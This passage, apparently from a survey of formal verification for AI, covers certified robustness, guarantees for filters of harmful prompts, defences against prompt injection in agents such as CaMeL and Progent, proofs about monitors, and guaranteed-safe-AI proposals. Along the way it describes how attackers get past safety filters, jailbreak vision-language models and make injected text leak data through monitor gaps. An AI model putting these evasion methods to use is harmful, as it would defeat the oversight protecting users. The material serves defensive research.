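which is impossible. A classical theorem, the Farkas lemma, guarantees that whenever linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them shows it this directly. The verifier supplies the weights and the checker only does the sum. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how this approach led to the first formally verified proof checker for neural networks, which checks proofs from Marabou.

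The proofs can be very long because their length depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*). Some of the verifier's shortcuts also have no matching proof rule, so users have to switch them off. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and proving that the simplification is safe, but they had not yet tested the idea. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps, which shortened proofs by 37 to 82% on average. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified checker, which lacks support for basic optimisations and so is limited to small networks. *PICID* writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read.

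Researchers can also prove once that a bounding method is sound, instead of checking every result. They normally write this proof by hand for each new method, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) aims to automate it. A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly, as happened with the shared library.

The competition does not yet require proofs, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Checked proofs would catch errors like those in the table, but they would not by themselves account for rounding in the deployed network, because they normally apply to a mathematical model of the network.

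### One definition for running and proving

Developers usually train a network in one program, convert it to another format and give the converted file to the verifier. If the conversion introduces a mistake, such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image, the verifier can produce a valid proof about a network that differs from the one they trained.

*TorchLean* tries to close this gap by defining the network once, in the proof language Lean, and using that definition to run, train and verify it. The definition can use exact numbers, intervals or an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic. For basic operations, the project proves that the 32-bit model matches exact calculation followed by rounding, as long as no number overflows. External verifiers can supply bounds, but these count as results only after Lean has checked them.

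*TorchLean* still relies on trust in several places. Its fast calculations use graphics hardware and vendor libraries that Lean cannot inspect, so users must assume that the results match the formal definition. The fully formal arithmetic is far too slow for large networks. One step in designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and about 20 minutes in Lean's model of 32-bit arithmetic.

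Lean's own methods proved at most six of 30 digit-recognition instances, while an external tool supplied candidate bounds for 13. Even those six checks used fast built-in arithmetic that Lean proofs can't cover. The project's main contribution so far is to state clearly which steps are proved and which are taken on trust.

A more direct approach is to verify the program code with tools made for ordinary software, which already model rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Adding the missing mathematical functions, such as tanh, barely helped.

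### Certificates for inputs already under attack

Even if the software is free of errors, a certificate doesn't show that a prediction is correct or that the image is unaltered, as the first section explained. Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers obscure this by calling the certified radius a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it only bounds the distance to the nearest change of label. These distances are the same only if the starting image is unaltered and correctly classified. Researchers can check this for labelled test images, but a deployed system can't check it for the images it receives. If an attacker has already altered the image, the nearest change of label may be a change back to the correct label.

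Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip searching inside the certified radius because no adversarial example exists there. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. In their view, the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification is that some inputs have no certificate.

That goes too far if attackers are confined to a known distance r. Suppose an altered image has a certified radius larger than r. The original image lies within r of it, so the model gives both images the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the model would have got the original wrong too, so the attack did not cause the error. To get a certificate for a label that the attack caused, an attacker must move the image further than the certified radius.

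Certified accuracy also limits the damage across a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would still classify about 49% of the test images correctly if an attacker altered every image by up to that distance. Nobody has to recognise which images are under attack. With 10,000 randomly chosen test images, certified accuracy on new images from the same source would normally be within about one percentage point of the test figure.

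Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay the same under attacks within the certified radius. The disagreement is about whether attackers stay within it, and usually nothing forces them to. Researchers chose small radii partly because people would not notice the changes, but many systems process images that nobody looks at. Certificates are more useful where something outside the model limits the change, such as a sensor with a known maximum error. Elsewhere they still have some value because they raise the size of the change an attacker needs. Cullen and colleagues concede this but fear that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections.

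### Rotations, patches and camera movements

Some harmless-looking changes are very large when measured pixel by pixel. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 672 values from one extreme to the other. This is an L2 distance of about 26, while the smoothing certificates reported earlier reach 3 at most. Adding a white sticker that covers 1% of the image, on a black background, changes the image by a distance of about 39. Ordinary L2 and L-infinity certificates therefore offer almost no protection against shifts, rotations or stickers.

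Some certificates are designed for such changes. For patches, the vote counting used against poisoned data also works on parts of an image. Suppose a model separately labels 224 overlapping vertical strips, one starting at each column and each 19 pixels wide, with strips at the right edge continuing at the left. The most common label wins. A patch 22 pixels wide touches at most 40 strips. Even if all 40 switch from the winner to the runner-up, the result stays the same if the lead was more than 80 votes, whatever the patch contains and wherever it appears. Levine and Feizi proposed a defence of this kind in 2020. Its weakness is that each vote is based on less than a tenth of the image.

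For rotations and camera movements, the attacker controls only one or two numbers, such as an angle. A verifier can take a small range of angles, find the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches, and prove the property for the box of all images within those bounds. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for indoor robots, using ranges such as 0.00025 degrees of rotation either way. Covering one degree in steps of that size would take 2,000 proofs. Wider steps need fewer proofs, but each box then contains many more images that no camera could produce.

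Smoothing can also add noise to the transformation instead of to the pixels. If a system votes over random changes in overall brightness, the usual formula gives a certified range of brightness changes, and the number of pixels no longer matters (ignoring values cut off at black or white). Rotations are harder because each one requires estimating values between pixels, so rotating a digital image twice is not quite the same as rotating it once by the total angle. The proof must allow for this error.

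When a change to an input has no known formula, a second network can imitate it. In one competition benchmark, an image generator slants handwritten digits, and verification tools must determine whether the classifier still recognises them. Six tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. But the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generator can produce, which may differ from the ones people write.

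### When the right answer changes

A certified radius can be too large, because a large enough change alters what the image shows. In the four-pixel image from the beginning, the top pixels are 0.9 and 0.8 and the bottom ones are 0.3 and 0.2. Darkening the top pixels by 0.5 and lightening the bottom ones by 0.5 makes the top pixels 0.4 and 0.3 and the bottom ones 0.8 and 0.7, so the correct label becomes "light below". A classifier with a certificate for "light above" at an L-infinity radius of 0.5 would be guaranteed to get the changed image wrong.

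Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They made changes small enough for a model's certificate to cover, but human judges saw a different digit in the altered images. The model kept its original answer, as the certificate guaranteed. Standard tests count this as a success because they treat the original label as correct everywhere within the radius. Training a model to ignore larger changes can therefore raise its certified accuracy while making it worse at detecting changes that alter the correct label.

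An L-infinity radius of 0.5 is always too large for images, since every image can then become the same uniform grey. The common limit of 8/255 is much safer because CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are much further apart than that, as described earlier, although a change smaller than the distance between them could still alter what a particular image shows. The largest sensible radius also varies from image to image, so a single radius for a whole dataset can be too small for some images and too large for others. For example, changing a few pixels can turn a 1 into a 7, while a photograph of a ship may still show a ship after far larger changes.

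## Which guarantees reach large language models?

Differential privacy already covers a complete language model, VaultGemma, because the privacy proof concerns the training algorithm, not the network. Guarantees about a model's behavior on a particular input are much harder to extend from images to text.

Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed by a small amount, so the natural measure of an attack is the number of changed tokens. This number is a poor guide to meaning. Deleting "not" reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the meaning. A position-by-position count is also misleading when the length changes, because one extra word at the start of a sentence shifts all the others, and every one of them counts as changed.

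A large language model also outputs a sequence instead of a label. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that smoothing becomes useless if every possible response counts as its own class. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and noisy copies of an input would rarely produce the same response twice.

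### Voting over damaged text

Nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word, but a classifier can still vote over damaged copies of a text. The usual methods mask, delete or randomly replace each token with some probability β. Suppose the noise masks tokens, and an attacker replaces d of them. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all d replacements, and the noisy copy then looks just like one made from the original text. The attack can therefore lower the top label's probability $p_A$ only to

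$$p_A'\;\ge\;p_A-(1-\beta^d)$$

With $p_A$ = 0.99 and a majority vote, masking 90% of the tokens certifies the label against six replacements, while masking half of them doesn't certify it against even one. A classifier can often tell from a tenth of the words whether a film review is favourable, but a chatbot can't follow instructions with nine in ten words missing. Token smoothing therefore suits classifiers, including filters that screen prompts, better than it suits the language model itself.

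Random deletion also gives a guarantee against insertions. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise deletes all d inserted tokens and leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original, so the label's probability is at least $\beta^d p_A$. With the same numbers, the guarantee again covers six tokens.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, protects a filter for harmful prompts without using noise. It runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the erased versions is the original, so the method rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

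The number of times the filter has to run depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a submitted prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be insertions, it has to run 21 times if the insertions all come at the end, about 1,800 times if they form a single block anywhere in the prompt, and about 7 × 10²⁰ times if they can be scattered.

Extra checks also cause more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass all of them. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks reject 19% of harmless prompts. If an attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, the result is a new prompt that the filter may miss.

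### Judging the response before the vote

Seferis and colleagues extend smoothing to generated text by sorting each response into a class. They add Gaussian noise to the image given to a vision-language model and leave the written prompt unchanged. A second model, the judge, then labels each response as harmful or harmless. The vote over these labels is an ordinary smoothed classifier, so the usual radius formula applies. In other versions, the classes are a robot's possible commands, or groups of responses that the judge classifies as equivalent in meaning.

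The experiments concerned attacks in which an altered image gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, such as how to rob a bank. The model was LLaVA 1.6 and the judge was Gemma 2. The main finding is that far fewer samples are enough if a smaller radius is acceptable. With n noisy copies and a 0.1% error rate, the average radius as a share of the largest possible one is roughly

$$1-\frac{5.4}{\sqrt n}$$

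This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The estimate assumes that the winning class usually has a probability of at least 0.7, and it matched the measurements well. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 reduced certified accuracy by about 15%. Certification took 2.8 seconds on four GPUs with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. For one of the four prompts shown in detail, there was nothing to certify because the model mostly gave harmful answers.

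Seferis and colleagues also prove that mistakes by the judge can only make the radius too small, as long as it is wrong less than half the time. But their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to mislabel a harmless response and a harmful one. Suppose 45% of the responses are harmless, and the judge recognises all of those but misses 20% of the harmful ones. It then labels 56% of the responses as harmless, and with enough samples the method certifies that most responses are harmless when 55% are harmful.

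Every certificate about harmful text depends on a classifier that can be wrong about what is harmful.

### Changing text and image together

An attacker who controls both the text and the image can defeat separate certificates for each. Suppose the label "unsafe" has a probability of 0.9 under noise, and an allowed change to either the text or the image can lower it by 0.3. Each certificate is valid alone because one change leaves the probability at 0.6, but both changes together could lower it to 0.3.

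In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore work out the worst case for both changes at once. They randomly replace tokens, add Gaussian noise to the image, and extend the half-space argument behind Gaussian smoothing to the combination. They test the method on 400 memes whose text and image each pass a safety filter alone but fail it together. To get a meme approved, the attacker may append tokens to the text and change the image within an L2 radius.

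Certified accuracy was 38% with three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5. The method certified almost nothing with five or more tokens. The table gives average limits for a subset of 100 memes on which at least one method worked.

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Smoothing the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

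When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the hybrid method certified an average of only 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that one or two words are often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, or the reverse. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a fast GPU.

The image radii look large next to those for ImageNet, but the filter uses a stricter rule than a majority vote. It flags an input if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. If half of the copies look unsafe, the radius is zero under a majority vote and 3.9σ under this rule. In the researchers' tests, an attack at the edge of the certified limits made about 74% of the noisy copies look safe on average. The certificates held, but a majority vote would have approved such inputs.

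A threshold this low is hard to use in practice. With 10,000 noisy copies, one unsafe verdict flags the input, so a harmless input passes only if every copy is judged safe. Yet an attacked input right at the threshold would produce no unsafe verdicts in 63% of such runs. Detecting it 99% of the time would take about 100,000 copies.

### A limit on filters

Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a filter that has to be much faster than the model cannot solve it in time, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable.

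Both results rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions. They show that such models exist, but not that every model can be attacked this way or that filters fail against ordinary attackers. They also do not rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, a model that itself recognises and refuses the hidden request, or restrictions on what the output can cause.

### Proofs about the transformer itself

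Verification needs no noise or votes, but the networks it can handle are far smaller than current language models. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about parts of GPT-2. Researchers who study a network's internals often describe what one attention head does on one input, and this paper checks whether such a finding holds for all slightly different inputs. In the second of GPT-2's twelve layers, a method based on zonotopes certified 47.9% of 480 such checks for changes of up to 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. The changes apply to the numbers that represent the tokens. Different tokens normally lie much further apart than 0.001, so changes this small almost certainly don't produce any other wording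 of the text. The proofs also don't cover the words GPT-2 would generate.

Much of the current work aims to tighten the bounds for attention. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) adds on-off variables to zonotopes so that they can follow the softmax function more closely. Computing exact bounds for these zonotopes takes exponential time, so the paper uses an optimisation method instead.

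For simpler models, verifiers can prove that real changes of wording won't alter the output on some texts. A verifier can draw a box around the representations of each word and its synonyms, then pass the boxes through the network. For 20 words with five choices each, one calculation covers about 95 trillion texts. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies this to document classifiers that read a text one token at a time and update a running state. In one set of experiments, interval bounds certified between 38.5% and 59% of documents against synonym swaps, while a method that mixes in CROWN's linear bounds certified between 9% and 48%. These models have no attention layers. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a sentence, because synonym swaps keep the number and order of the words.

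### Restricting what injected text can do

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them. Training the model to ignore such instructions helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. It also cites a study that attacked twelve published defences with methods designed for each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

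The alternative is to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit the consequences. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and other untrusted text and answers the program's questions about it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
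4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and refuses calls that break it.

An injected email can still make the second model give a false answer, but it cannot add a tool call to the program. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The design uses nearly three times as many tokens, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to adopt it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the restricted form of Python used for the programs is hard to analyse, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

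Progent, a later system, is easier to add to an existing agent because it only checks each tool call against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, and it reduced attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack, and a stronger one might work.

### What has been proved about agents

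CaMeL's designers argued for its security without a formal proof. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives such proofs for simplified agents, all checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection tells the attacker no more about the user's private data than the reference agent would reveal.

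For example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects "send your calendar" gains nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because the reference agent never sends that code.

Dongol's main theorem applies to agents whose tool calls all pass through a monitor. Such an agent is secure for every plan if the monitor permanently withdraws all the tools an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The monitor silently refuses each injected call, so the attacker sees the same messages as they would from the reference agent. The theorem requires almost no assumptions about the language model, which may obey any injected instruction and put any private data into the call. However,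 if sending email is one of the withdrawn tools, the agent can't read an email and then reply to it.

Less drastic protections have gaps:

- If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use up the approval and send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this, although the time at which the message goes out can still reveal whether some private value equals it.
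- Tags like CaMeL's stop private data from leaving directly. But if the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the second model's answer, an injection can make that answer depend on private data. Neither message carries a private tag, so the check allows both. Each such choice leaks one bit, and 14 bits are enough for a four-digit code.
- Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it gives no protection in the worst case, because a model may ignore the marks.

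CaMeL has a stricter mode that also tags values with the conditions they depend on, which is meant to close the second gap. Dongol leaves analyzing this mode for later work.

The proofs apply only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes. They cover leaks of private data but not other damage, such as files deleted by an injection. The main theorem treats each injection as a single tool call and assumes that neither private data nor the monitor's outputs affect when the model follows one. The monitor must also receive every call and every untrusted text, so a browser outside its control would break the guarantee.

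The basic definition also allows some leaks. Suppose an assistant normally tells anyone whether a guessed password is right. If an injection makes it send the whole password, it still counts as secure, because for any two passwords, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before the secret is known, and the main theorem proves security under that definition.

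## Can the safety of a whole system be proved?

The agent proofs in the previous section covered a language model together with its monitor and tools. Engineers can take a similar approach when a neural network steers a vehicle whose motion follows known equations. They write down what counts as safe and try to prove that the network and the vehicle together meet that definition.

### A network in a control loop

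The state of a vehicle is a list of numbers such as position, speed and angle. At fixed intervals, the network reads the state and outputs a command, which applies until the next reading. A verifier starts with the set of all allowed starting states. It bounds the commands the network can output for those states, then uses the equations of motion to bound the states the vehicle can be in before the next reading. The result is a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in and usually some that it couldn't. If none of the reachable sets for successive intervals contains an unsafe state, the safety property holds for the period covered.

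Proving safety over many steps is difficult because each step's error feeds into the next. Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the command is u = −x, and each step changes x to x + 0.5u. The true range halves at every step. A verifier that tracks only the range of u, ignoring its dependence on x, gets a range of ±1.5 after one step and ±58 after ten. One that keeps u as a formula in x, as linear bounds do, gets ±0.001 after ten steps. Results for real networks fall in between, because linear bounds preserve most but not all of the link between state and command.

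Reachable sets cover a limited time. To prove that a system settles at a target eventually, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of remaining energy. It is zero at the target, and for every other state x in a region that the system cannot leave,

$$V(x)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(F(x))<V(x)$$

where F(x) is the state one step later. In the toy example, V = x² works because each step divides it by four. A barrier function B proves that a system never becomes unsafe. It is at most 0 on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones, and whenever B(x) is at most 0, so is B(F(x)). The system can therefore never cross from one side to the other.

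If random disturbances affect the system, the proof can use a function that is never negative and whose expected value never rises. If that function starts at 0.01 or less and is at least 1 on every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

All these conditions are claims about every state in a region, so a neural network verifier can check them, even when V or B is itself a trained network. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, proposes that AI search for such functions while a small, trusted program checks them. But the check has to cover the whole region, which can be hard even for small systems, as the drone stability benchmark described earlier showed.

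### The network and the flight

Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. That is a property of the networks, but whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how the pilot responds, how quickly the aircraft can climb and what the networks advise a second later.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes the flight. A related system, VerticalCAS, gives the pilot new advice every second. The other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it. The property requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. After each piece of advice, the pilot may choose among a few accelerations. The table shows the results for two kinds of pilot.

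| Descent rate at the start (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the networks and starting positions are identical and only the pilot's response differs. If the network advises a climb at once, the pilot can accelerate upwards at between a quarter and a third of gravity. When the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, the middle acceleration keeps them at least 102.8 feet apart, while the weakest lets the gap shrink to 97.7 feet.

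The violations at the two faster rates were unavoidable from that starting point, whatever the network advised. At 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb the model allows leaves only 99.5 feet after two seconds.

The property also differs from the danger it represents, a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same time. The property checks only the vertical distance, during ten seconds in which the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. A violation is therefore not yet a near-collision, and a proof does not cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. The two fixed strategies also do not cover everything a pilot might do. With three choices of acceleration per second, there can be 59,049 sequences, and one that brings the aircraft closer now may lead to better advice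 later.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

VerticalCAS was one of 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition for neural controllers, in which four tools took part. The systems had two to 12 state variables, and no controller had more than about a thousand neurons.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Three tools proved it |
| Cruise control behind another car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
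| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled the full problem |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |

The number of state variables does not explain which problems remained unsolved. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a verifier has to pass its bounds through the network 500 times. The tool CORA succeeded only with the range of each starting value reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starting states.

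Sasaki and colleagues say the docking problem is hard because its safety condition is a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft and is non-linear in the state variables. The thin margin probably matters too, since at the nearest corner of the starting set the highest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the property after the range of starting velocities was halved.

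Training can make controllers easier to verify, as it does for classifiers. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one that its developers had trained on sets of states instead of single states. But the tools advanced little in a year. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the outcomes were also the same, with few exceptions.

Timing assumptions can also reverse a result. Three tools proved the pendulum property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation.

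### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of proof to advanced AI in general. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof that covers all cases or a bound on a probability:

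$$\Pr_{\text{model}}[\text{the system violates the specification}]\le p$$

In the flight benchmark, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the pilot's possible accelerations, and the specification is the 100-foot rule.

The proposal rests on the argument that tests cannot give enough confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also say that if a car drives a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The usual 95% upper confidence limit would be three failures per million miles. The estimate may also stop being accurate if other drivers start behaving more aggressively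 around autonomous cars.

This approach doesn't require verifying a huge neural network. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller can be an AI that nobody understands. Before each action, the monitor checks that the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards in every situation the world model allows. If the check fails, the backup takes over. The proof then has to cover only the monitor, the backup and the world model.

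### What the funded work has produced

Much of the funding for this idea comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched the programme, and Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, now directs it. In April 2025, nine British teams received money to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

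The plan has changed since then. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme cancelled its work on training specialised AI systems because general models were likely to gain the same abilities anyway. It later dropped the second phase of its physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann also gives a political reason. The original plan was to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, but it now looks less likely that countries will agree in time.

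By late 2026 the programme had mostly produced theory, tools and models. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams are working towards a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and is now developing tools with companies. The programme does not seem to have produced any deployed AI system with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the physical world so far.

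### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible outside narrow engineering problems. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design.

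Both can be right, because it is possible to know the laws without having a model that can be used in a proof. For example, nobody could use quantum field theory to prove that a drug is safe, even if the theory is complete. Another participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay observed that engineers choose different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and rely on experiments to know which ones work.

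Supporters answer that the model need not be exact. A conservative model allows everything that could happen and some things that couldn't, so a proof about the model also holds for reality. VerticalCAS offers a small example of modeling a person this way, by letting the pilot choose any acceleration from a list. It also shows the drawback, because allowing one more kind of pilot produced a violation where there had been a proof. The model still leaves out pilots who ignore the advice altogether.

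The problem is much worse for an AI system that talks to people. One critic of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. A model that allows every reaction a person might have would include harmful reactions to nearly all messages, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. A narrower model would let the verifier approve useful answers, but nobody could prove that it covers all real people.

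Attackers can also exploit what a proof's model of the system leaves out. A proof that software never reveals a cryptographic key doesn't rule out an attacker working out the key by measuring the chip's power consumption. Omohundro would extend the proofs to hardware and the information it leaks, but every extension requires new assumptions about what an attacker can measure or do.

A learned world model might cover more than people can write by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that AI systems learn from experience and that can still be formally analyzed. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. Planning makes this worse because an AI system that searches for the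 action with the best predicted outcome will tend to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Proponents also object to the idea that they promise perfection. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson that a specification can include probabilities and need not guarantee a failure rate of 0%. That makes the goal more realistic, but the bound still depends on the model:

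$$\Pr[\text{harm}]\;\le\;p+\Pr[\text{the model or specification is wrong}]$$

If the verifier proves that p is at most one in a million and there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total bound is about 2%. No theorem gives the second probability. Monitoring can reduce it by checking whether the world still behaves as the model allows. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking the model, though one critic called such monitoring pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee.

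### Defining harm

Writing the specification is a separate obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, though theoretical definitions exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm for particular settings.

One commenter on Dickson's essay argues that proving a program does what its developer wants, even under attack, is difficult but possible in principle, while proving that it harms nothing else is far harder. For example, the program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. A proof that a piece of synthetic DNA is safe would need a comparable model of the human body.

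The narrow cases work because the separation between aircraft or a program's memory use can be defined without a general theory of harm. Some statements about a network's internals can be too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a small part of a vision network gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a region. That specification is exact, but it does not cover whether the output is good.

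### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann recalls that verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote code and proved it correct, succeeding 82%, 44% or 27% of the time, depending on the proof language. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the proof language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI also speeds up writing verifiers, as Vibecheck showed.

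In all these cases, the AI received a specification or a clear goal. This matters because a program that copies a file unchanged instead of compressing it also satisfies the zlib theorem. So does a program whose output no other software can read, or one that crashes when an attacker sends it a damaged file. Ruling out each of these failures requires a separate theorem, which someone has to think of.

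Even specialists make mistakes with simple specifications. The VerticalCAS description gives the advised climb rate as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The real system uses feet per minute. A verifier using the published figure would model a pilot who never reaches the advised rate and so never stops accelerating. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the standard file format for network properties had no well-defined syntax, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version with a formal grammar appeared in 2026.

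AI can write specifications too. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of small programs in Lean, tested models on writing specifications, code and proofs. The best model at the time got about half of the specifications right but completed fewer than 5% of the proofs. Provers have improved greatly since. But the specifications could be graded only because people had already written correct ones for comparison, and none exist for a new system.

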